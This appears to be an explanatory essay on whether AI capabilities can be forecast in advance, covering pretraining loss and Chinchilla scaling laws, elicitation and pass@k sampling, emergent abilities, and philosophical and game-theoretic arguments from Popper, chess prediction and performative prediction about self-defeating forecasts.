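# Can an AI system's future capabilities be forecast before any system has them?

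## What does it mean to forecast an ability that no system has shown?

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to work out what an AI system will be able to do before anyone can test it. Developers want such forecasts because they pay for a large training run before they know what the resulting model will be able to do. The computing alone for a leading model cost roughly $500 million at the start of 2026, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Regulators and the people who write companies' safety policies want forecasts because safeguards take time to build, and a dangerous ability that nobody predicted will probably appear before safeguards against it are ready.

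Most of the debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

### From text to a test score

Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing power. Developers feed the model a huge body of text, and at every point the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is everything after that. It includes further training on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a maths problem.

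Pretraining loss is the model's average error at guessing the next token. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. One that always split its probability evenly between two candidates, one of them correct, would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, which in the second case comes to 2. Log-perplexity is therefore the same number as loss, and OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses perplexity and loss interchangeably.

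Loss leaves out much of what affects a model's capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index, a single scale fitted to many tests at once. The difference in scores arose after pretraining.

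Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Bengio and colleagues write that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025. But better models do not always need more compute. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

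Effective compute is an attempt to measure the gains from bigger training runs and better methods on one scale. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, then a run of 10^25 FLOP with that method counts as 3 × 10^25. The multiplier is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how fast methods improve, ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The multiplier can also change with scale. In one comparison of a modern design with an older one, it was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16.

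A task score is a model's result on a particular test in one set-up, usually the share of problems it solves. A capability is what the system can do with the best reasonable prompting, tools and tuning, which can be far more than it does by default. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that were poor at adding large numbers but improved sharply when prompted to work step by step. A model may also refuse a task it could do, or stop halfway through.

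Researchers call the work of closing this gap elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score a model would reach if it were enhanced about as much as a motivated bad actor would enhance it. It concedes that further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point to stop. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

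### Ways of not having an ability yet

"No system can do this yet" can describe quite different situations, and one small programming task can illustrate them. The model sees a function that scrambles a string by cycling the characters in each group of three, and it has to write the function that unscrambles the string. The task comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues released in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem has unit tests, which are short programs that run an answer and check the output.

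**Nobody has trained the model.** A GPT model with 12 billion parameters (weights), and no special training on code, solved none of the 164 problems when it had one try at each. OpenAI then trained such models on 159 gigabytes of Python and got Codex, which solved 28.8%. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained GPT model made training faster but the final result no better, which suggests that Codex learned the skill from the new data rather than already having it from GPT. Before that training, a forecast of whether a model would write the unscrambling function was about a model that did not yet exist.

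An existing model may have an ability that nobody has drawn out. If Codex fails the task in a plain test, the fault may lie in the test. Further fine-tuning on correct standalone functions raised its overall score from 28.8% to 37.7%. When Chen and colleagues also generated 100 answers per problem and kept the one to which the model had given the highest average probability, the score reached 44.5%. In this case, the forecaster has to estimate how much more a better method could get out of the existing model. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities, so the line between drawing out an ability and training a new one is blurry.

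**The model succeeds too rarely for an ordinary test to notice.** This is what actually happened with the unscrambling task. Codex wrote a correct answer with probability 0.005 per try, so a test with a single try would record a failure 199 times out of 200. If p is the chance of success on one try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

a quantity that *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict from small samples. For p = 0.005 it comes to about 39% with 100 tries and over 99% with 1,000. Across all of HumanEval, Codex solved 70.2% of the problems with 100 tries at each.

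An average score over single tries doesn't show whether a model is unable to solve a problem or just unreliable at it. A score of 28.8% could mean that a model always solves 28.8% of the problems and never solves the rest, or that it solves every problem 28.8% of the time. If the model had 100 tries at each problem and needed only one success, its score would stay at 28.8% in the first case and rise to nearly 100% in the second. *Blind Spots* (2026) separates the two by giving models 32 tries at each of a set of command-line tasks. On one test, a small model, Tmax-9B, trailed the much stronger GLM-5.2 by 17.7 percentage points with a single try and by 8.0 with 32, so much of its apparent inability, though not all, was unreliability.

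A score of zero is even harder to interpret, because it does not prove that a model lacks the ability. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the share of a set of competitive programming problems that the small model Gemma-2B solved from 0.02% with one try per problem to 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the problems even with 10,000 tries. But when n independent tries at a problem all fail, the true success rate on that problem could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1 in 3,300 for 10,000 tries. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured lower rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* by sampling until a success appeared, with a cap of around 100,000 tries. They found small models with success rates on the order of 1 in 100,000.

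Whether one success in 200 amounts to an ability depends on whether it can be told apart from the other 199 answers. With unit tests, a program can discard the failures with almost no effort. Without an automatic check, the success may be worthless because nobody can find it. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of tries at maths problems from 100 to 10,000 raised the share for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick one answer, the best gain was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A harmful output, however, can do damage without anyone picking it out. A model that answers a billion queries will produce a one-in-a-million output about a thousand times, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) is an attempt to estimate such risks from a small test set.

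### What a forecast can be about

Pretraining loss is the easiest thing to forecast. Developers choose the model size, the amount of data and the compute in advance, and loss tends to fall smoothly as these grow. A formula fitted to small training runs, called a scaling law, can therefore predict the loss of a large one. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

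Loss is easy to forecast when the inputs are known, but much harder to forecast from the date alone. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. An outsider who extended the earlier trend in January 2026 would have underestimated the pace by a factor of about seven. Someone inside the company who knew the training plans would presumably have done better.

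Task scores are harder to forecast than loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to extend scaling laws to task scores as "substantially noisier and less reliable". One complication is that post-training can change scores a lot, so two models with similar pretraining compute can score very differently.

Forecasting when a model will reach a given score also requires forecasting who will build the model, when, and with how much money and compute. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Such a forecast could be wrong because the experts misjudged the technology or how much investors would spend on it.

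The hardest thing to forecast is a model's real-world effect, such as how much it would help a novice build a biological weapon. That depends on the novice, the materials and safeguards, and what the novice would have managed without the model. Test results are a poor guide to real-world effect even in harmless cases. Bengio and colleagues, who call this problem the "evaluation gap", cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. Those companies could test their models at will. A forecaster has no model to test, and nobody can yet measure the effect properly even once the model exists.

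### What makes a forecast checkable

The claim "AI will soon be much better at coding" is useless as a forecast because it cannot turn out wrong. A checkable forecast names a quantity and a date (or another fixed point, such as the end of a training run) and gives a probability or a range, as the FrontierMath forecast does. But no single outcome can show that a 50% forecast was wrong, so forecasters need to make many of them before anyone can see whether about half come true.

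A forecast also needs a baseline, a simple method that it should beat, which is usually extending last year's trend. For warnings that an ability is about to appear, the equivalent check is the rate of false alarms, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) dismisses indicators that lack such a check as "weather lore, not weather forecasting". The researchers tested an early-warning signal on training runs in which the ability could not develop, because they had removed the necessary data or changed the model's architecture. The signal gave no false alarms in ten such runs on simple languages, but gave false alarms in all ten runs on a language they had designed as a trap.

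Timing also matters. A registered prediction is one that the forecaster writes down before the result could be known. OpenAI registered a prediction of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval before training finished, using only information from before it began. The prediction left out the 15 hardest problems, because a success rate close to zero in small models gives very little to extrapolate from. It therefore covered only problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve, even though GPT-4 itself had not finished training.

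A backtest checks a forecasting method on results that already existed when the method was built. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, for instance, uses up to about 100 tries per problem to predict success rates with as many as 1,000, and compares the predictions with a withheld set of 10,000 tries. Withholding the data helps, but a researcher can still see that a method fails, adjust it and run the test again, and readers will usually hear only about the version that worked. Registering predictions in advance prevents this but yields far fewer cases. A company can also keep quiet about registered predictions that failed, unless someone outside the company holds a copy.

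Whether future capabilities can be forecast therefore depends on what is being forecast, how far ahead and with how much error. The target could be loss, a task score, a date or a real-world effect. The distance could be measured in years or in multiples of compute. OpenAI's HumanEval predictions, for example, spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute and involved no calendar dates. A forecast that is off by ten points on a coding test may be good enough for planning a product, but it could be useless for deciding whether the next model will cross the line at which its developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

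## Is there a barrier in principle?

More data and better methods might shrink a ten-point error in forecasting a coding test score. But several philosophers have argued that some forecasts are impossible however much data the forecaster has. They were writing about history, physics and human choice, so their arguments must be adapted somewhat before they apply to an AI system that does not exist yet.

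### Predicting a discovery

The best-known of these arguments comes from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science. His target was any theory that claimed to have found laws of history and could therefore foretell its next stage. He gave the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. Its core is this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
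2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, which Popper defends by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. Popper found this convincing but conceded that it was not a logical proof.

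The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point in *After Virtue* (1981) using the example of the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a neighbour will soon invent the wheel has to describe a wheel to explain the prediction. As The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarises the argument, describing a wheel already amounts to inventing it.

The AI version of the argument is that nobody can predict future abilities because they depend on training methods that nobody has thought of or can predict.

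Premise 2 fails to distinguish predicting that a question will be answered from predicting what the answer will be. In 1990 a mathematician with no idea how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem could still have bet that someone would prove it before 2000, and would have won when Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994. Similarly, a forecaster can estimate how fast training methods will improve without knowing what the improvements will be. The estimates of that speed that Epoch AI collected vary too widely to be much of a basis for a forecast, but this is a measurement problem rather than a logical one.

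The invention of the wheel is a harder case than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody had the concept of a wheel beforehand. Forecasters have to be able to describe what they are forecasting. Nobody could have forecast a score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, before someone had the idea of such a test. Similarly, no list of forecasts will include a future model's ability if nobody has thought of that ability. This part of MacIntyre's argument holds, and it is a problem for safety work because developers can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. Forecasters can at best estimate the probability of "something serious that is not on the list". That estimate is hard to check, and preparing for an unspecified danger is harder still.

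Popper also claimed less than his conclusion suggests. In the same preface he limited the argument to developments "influenced by the growth of our knowledge", and he accepted predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. A scaling law is such a prediction, conditional on the method, the data and the compute. When OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, it knew which method it would use, so it did not have to foresee any discovery. Popper's argument is a much stronger objection to a forecast for ten years ahead, because by then developers will probably be using methods that nobody has invented yet.

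### Predicting oneself

Popper believed he had proved premise 2 by showing that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published an early version of the proof in 1950. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) divides that version into three arguments.

Two of the possible barriers are about information. To predict its own future exactly, a machine needs a full description of its present state. But the description is part of that state, so it has to include a description of the description, and so on. If a machine has a million bits of memory, all in use, then unless the contents compress well, a complete record of them would fill the whole memory and leave no room to calculate anything.

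Popper's remaining argument draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question of this type about the information it holds at that time. He argued that because the machine cannot decide the later question, it cannot decide the earlier one either. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a predictor need not answer mathematical questions. Engineers could build one that prints an error message whenever it receives such a question, and the machine could predict that message. Takács still defends the conclusion that a physical agent cannot predict itself, but Rummens and Cuypers suggest that even Popper did not find his 1950 arguments fully convincing.

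Even if the argument about memory is sound, it rules out only a complete prediction. The number of HumanEval problems a model will solve is a whole number from 0 to 164, which fits in eight bits. A machine can easily store that much about its own future, but whether it can predict the number correctly is an empirical question. In any case, the forecaster is usually somebody else, such as a research team extrapolating from small models.

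A developer faces a milder version of the problem, because the next model depends on the developer's own choices. MacIntyre listed people's inability to predict some of their own future actions as another source of unpredictability. A company that has not decided how much compute to buy cannot settle that choice by forecasting, but it can still forecast what it would get for each budget.

Rummens and Cuypers think a different argument works better, and it needs no assumptions about memory. One machine has to predict whether a second machine will output 0 or 1, and has to reveal its prediction first. The second machine is programmed to read the prediction and output the opposite, so any prediction the first machine reveals will be wrong.

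Unlimited computing power does not help the predictor, and neither does a complete description of how the second machine works. Suppose the predictor prints 0 by default whenever it can't find a solution. Anyone can then work out that the second machine will output 1. The predictor can compute this too, but if it printed 1, the second machine would output 0.

The obstacle comes from revealing the forecast to a system that reacts to it. If the predictor keeps its answer secret, the second machine can't use that answer to do the opposite, so the answer can be right. Asking for a less detailed forecast doesn't help here, because the forecast is already a single bit.

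### Predicting the winner but not the moves

An argument about chess helps to sort out what remains of Popper's case. It goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Someone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position could make the same moves.
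2. That person would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
3. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves, at least without a machine's help.

This argument seems right, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. A weaker player can still predict some of a stronger player's moves, for instance when only one is legal. Someone with a copy of the program can predict its moves by running it, though a forecaster has no copy of a model that hasn't been trained yet. The argument also doesn't imply that weak players are predictable, and a beginner's blunders can be very hard to guess.

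The more confident weaker players are in a chess program's strength, the more confident they can be that it will win, even though they find its next move harder to guess. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to steer the game towards a win, as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out.

The *level* of an ability is how well a system does at a stated task. Its *content* is the particular moves, proofs, programs or ideas with which the system does it. Chess ratings forecast level and nothing else. In the standard Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

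E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula contains no information about chess moves.

People were forecasting the strength of chess computers long before Deep Blue. In 1968 David Levy, a chess master, bet the AI researcher John McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won the bet. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions and compared them with two simple extrapolations, one based on the number of positions programs could examine per second and the other on the yearly gain in playing strength. Neither extrapolation required knowing how a future program would play.

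Popper's argument about discovery mostly holds for the content of future discoveries, since nobody can write down next year's training method today without having invented it. But it doesn't rule out forecasting how well a system will perform. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval without predicting any of the code GPT-4 would write. The argument about memory likewise rules out predicting a machine's complete future state, but not its score. The argument about a machine that does the opposite of what is predicted also applies to forecasts of performance, which can defeat themselves as easily as any other forecast if somebody reads them and reacts.

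A forecast of how capable a system will be is sometimes not enough. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a model due next year will find serious flaws in widely used software. That prediction could justify hiring more security engineers, but they would not know which flaws to fix, because the forecaster could not name the flaws without finding them first.

The chess argument also gives no way to measure the level of a system that does not exist. Confidence in a program's next win usually comes from its earlier games, and even those can mislead. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, as Arbital's *Deep Blue* records, but lost the rematch a year later. A forecaster has to infer the level of a model that nobody has trained from other models.

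### Forecasts that change the outcome

Reflexivity occurs when making, publishing or testing a forecast changes the thing forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). An AI example shows why it might seem that no published forecast could be right. A respected forecaster announces a high probability that some developer will train a model with a certain dangerous ability next year. Governments and developers become alarmed and slow down, so the probability falls. The forecaster then publishes a lower number, governments and developers relax, and the probability rises again.

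Two papers from 1954 showed that this doesn't follow. Herbert Simon was writing about election polls, which can change how people vote. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, were writing about markets, where a price forecast can change how much suppliers produce. Their reply was that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. Let p be the announced forecast and f(p) the outcome that follows from announcing it. A correct public forecast is then a number for which

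f(p) = p.

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. One must exist if the forecast and the outcome lie in the same closed interval, such as 0 to 1, and f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. For a single number between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1. Since it changes without jumps, it must equal zero somewhere in that range. Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to many quantities at once.

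Suppose that in the AI example

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

If the forecaster announces a probability of zero, nobody takes precautions and the true probability is 0.9. Each ten percentage points added to the announced probability lower the true one by five, so if the forecaster announces p, the true probability is 0.9 − 0.5p. The forecast is correct when 0.9 − 0.5p = p, which gives p = 0.6. If the forecaster announces 60%, people take just enough precautions to lower the true probability to 60%.

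A forecaster who ignored the reaction would announce 0.9 and bring about 0.45. Announcing 0.45 would then bring about 0.675, and announcing 0.675 would bring about 0.5625. The error halves each time, so in this example even a naive forecaster who keeps announcing the last result ends up near 0.6, if the situation repeats and the reaction stays the same.

The naive method fails when the reaction is stronger. If f(p) = 1 − p, the correct forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.9 will alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. To find the answer directly, the forecaster has to know f, which is a demanding requirement, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. It includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief gives a different correct answer. So a correct public forecast can exist even if no forecaster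 ever finds it.

More than one forecast can also be correct. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Developers who speed up because they expect their rivals to speed up are trackers. Suppose that announcing a forecast p leads to an outcome f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, where a high forecast sets off a race and a low one calms developers. This function has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. A forecaster who announces 0 will be right, and so will one who announces 1, so accuracy alone gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the announcement that avoids a race.

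The 1954 result also does not cover every kind of correctness. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### When the reaction jumps

Continuity is a natural assumption for an election with millions of voters, but it is much less safe for a safety policy with a cut-off. Suppose a developer promises to halt training if the forecast probability that the next model will have a dangerous ability reaches 50%. If training continues, the true probability is 0.8. If training halts, it is 0.1, because somebody else might still build the model. Then

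f(p) = 0.8 when p is below 0.5, and f(p) = 0.1 when p is 0.5 or more.

There is no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still correct once it is announced. If the forecaster announces a probability below the cut-off, training goes ahead and the true probability is 80%, which is above the cut-off. If the forecaster announces a probability above the cut-off, training stops and the true probability is 10%, which is below it. The forecaster may therefore understand the situation perfectly and still have no correct number to publish, much like the machine that could not print the right answer.

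Randomising the forecast partly solves the problem. The forecaster could announce a number just under 50% with probability 4/7 and exactly 50% with probability 3/7. The event would then happen half the time on average, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always achieve this match on average, however abruptly the outcome responds to the forecast, and can learn how from repeated trials without knowing f beforehand. But in the halting example the event happens 80% of the time after one announcement and 10% after the other, so matching on average is of little use. The developer would in effect be deciding by lottery whether to halt. The learning method also needs many comparable trials, because its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number, and a developer does not train hundreds of comparable frontier models.

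A better solution is to make the forecast conditional. "If training continues, the probability is 80%" stays correct whether or not the developer halts, and the developer can still use it as the trigger for halting. The drawback is that a halt makes the forecast impossible to check, so a forecaster who raised a false alarm can always claim that the danger was real. Alternatively, the developer could strengthen safeguards gradually as the forecast rises. The actual probability would then vary continuously with the published forecast, so at least one forecast would still be correct after publication.

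### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers now study these feedback effects under the name performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis from a single announced number to predictive models. In one of its examples, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ, the resulting data are called D(θ). The model is *performatively stable* if no other parameters would fit D(θ) better. Retraining on D(θ) then returns the same model, so a performatively stable model is a fixed point of retraining.

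Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model when

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the error measure. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that a change in the forecast must move the outcome by less than the change itself. The function 0.9 − 0.5p meets the condition and 1 − p does not. They also give an example with a cut-off, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 without end.

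A stable forecast does not always have the smallest possible error. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error on the data it brings about, and a forecaster can sometimes lower the error by influencing the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5), the stable forecast is 75%, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. But a forecast of about 83% has a slightly lower squared error, even though heads comes up only about 77% of the time, because the exaggerated forecast makes heads more likely and the coin more predictable.

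Forecasters can sometimes influence the result they predict. A developer that has announced a score for its next model can keep training until the model reaches it. The forecast would then come true, but it would be poor evidence that anyone can predict what a given amount of training will produce.

### What the arguments leave to evidence

The arguments rule out describing a discovery in full before anyone has made it, predicting every move of a stronger player without help, and publishing a correct unconditional forecast when the reaction to any published forecast would make it false. If Popper was right about memory, they also rule out a machine's complete prediction of itself. They don't prevent a research team from forecasting how well a planned model will do on an existing test, particularly if the team keeps the forecast sealed or states it conditionally. Lohse (2024) reaches a similar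 conclusion about the social sciences in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, where he examines three arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle and finds that none succeeds.

Although there is no barrier in principle, forecasts can still be wrong. In 1958, four years after his paper on election forecasts, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. A better forecast was logically possible, but it would have needed a reliable link between something measurable at the time and how well later programs would play. Whether such links exist for language models, and how far they can be extrapolated before they fail, are empirical questions.

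## Why can loss be predicted from small runs when task scores often cannot?

For pretraining loss, a reliable link between small models and large ones does exist, and it fits on one line. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. The final losses roughly followed

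L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers chose the other five numbers to make the formula fit their runs.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can be sure which name follows "My sister's name is"). A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even if training went perfectly. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with a limited number of updates to the model's weights. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

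Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That made it more than four times as large as the models behind the formula. With their published constants, the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10^9)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Most of the 1.94 is E, which no amount of compute can remove. Doubling the number of parameters would lower the predicted loss by only about 0.018, and doubling the data would lower it by about 0.029. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so doubling both would quadruple it.

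### How far to trust the loss law

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They found two mistakes. The 2022 paper had rounded its constants, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original researchers later confirmed. The corrected formula is

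L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

| Constants | E | Size term for Chinchilla | Data term for Chinchilla | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The two predictions differ by less than 2%, but they divide the loss very differently, which matters when a developer decides how to split compute between model size and training data. The 2022 constants imply that the best ratio for a compute budget like Chinchilla's is about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used because its other two estimation methods had supported it. So a formula can predict the loss quite well and still be a poor guide to lowering it.

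Researchers still use the same formula, but they fit their own constants. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), for example, estimates all five from new runs. The constants depend on the training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports values of E ranging from 1.37 for one dataset to 2.40 for another. A forecaster therefore can't simply apply Chinchilla's constants to another model.

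Researchers also have to try many training settings before small runs reveal a law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters while varying settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. They saw no law with 4 settings per model size, could not estimate one reliably with 16, and got an accurate one only with 256. That law held up on models about eight times larger than the largest they had fitted. But when they repeated the exercise with fresh samples of runs, the estimates of E varied wildly. This is a serious problem for long extrapolations, because E makes up more of the predicted loss the further out the forecast goes.

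Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found a similar weakness in the original Chinchilla data. The formula fitted all the runs well, but its predictions got worse when they fitted it only to the lower-compute runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times more compute. Their replacement simulates a simplified version of training step by step. It predicted losses at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs, for models of up to 2 billion parameters. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which cut the error for larger models by about two thirds on one large set of runs but barely helped with the runs furthest from the fitted ones.

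Loss is therefore predictable as long as the developer keeps the recipe and the data fixed, tunes the small runs properly and does not extrapolate too far. Developers can often meet all of these conditions.

### How a smooth loss becomes a sudden jump

Lower loss usually brings better test scores. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times larger and had seen about a quarter as much text. The 2022 formula gives a loss of about 1.98 for a model with Gopher's size and training data, only 0.05 above Chinchilla's. On MMLU, an exam-style test with 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 67.6% for Chinchilla and 60.0% for Gopher. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, and a forecaster could not have used the formula to predict which ones. One was college mathematics, where Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 37%.

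Loss is an average over an enormous number of small predictions, so no single one affects it much. But under exact-match scoring, a test answer earns a point only if every token is right. If the correct answer is 30 tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^30.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per answer token | Fully correct answers |
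|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.002% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 4% |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 74% |

The loss falls steadily down the table, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the models at 0.70 and 0.80 would both usually score zero. Someone who saw only those two scores would have no reason to expect further progress of the same kind to raise the score to 74%.

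A sudden jump can still be predictable. Anyone who knew how the per-token probability was rising could calculate the whole right-hand column in advance. In practice, this is difficult for two reasons. Errors within an answer are rarely independent, because a model that makes an early mistake tends to stay wrong. The calculation also requires the probability of the tokens in these particular answers, which are a tiny and unusual part of the text over which the pretraining loss is averaged.

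### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models performed no better than chance, but performance rose sharply above a certain model size. They called these abilities emergent. The finding worried people concerned with safety because it suggested that a dangerous ability could appear in a large model even if smaller ones had shown no sign of it.

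Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers measured performance. Exact-match scoring makes steady progress look like a sudden jump, as in the table above, and on a test with few questions, a success rate of 0.1% is indistinguishable from zero. With a metric that gives partial credit, or with many more test questions, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

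That explanation covers many cases but not all. Du and colleagues (2024) argued that performance on some tasks stays at chance until pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and becomes predictable only after that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" after a change of metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

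A program with one wrong token in thirty may not run at all, so a developer who wants to know whether the next model can write working programs needs the all-or-nothing score. A smooth metric helps only if the forecaster can convert it back into that score. This conversion can be hard even for multiple-choice tests, which look much simpler than writing programs.

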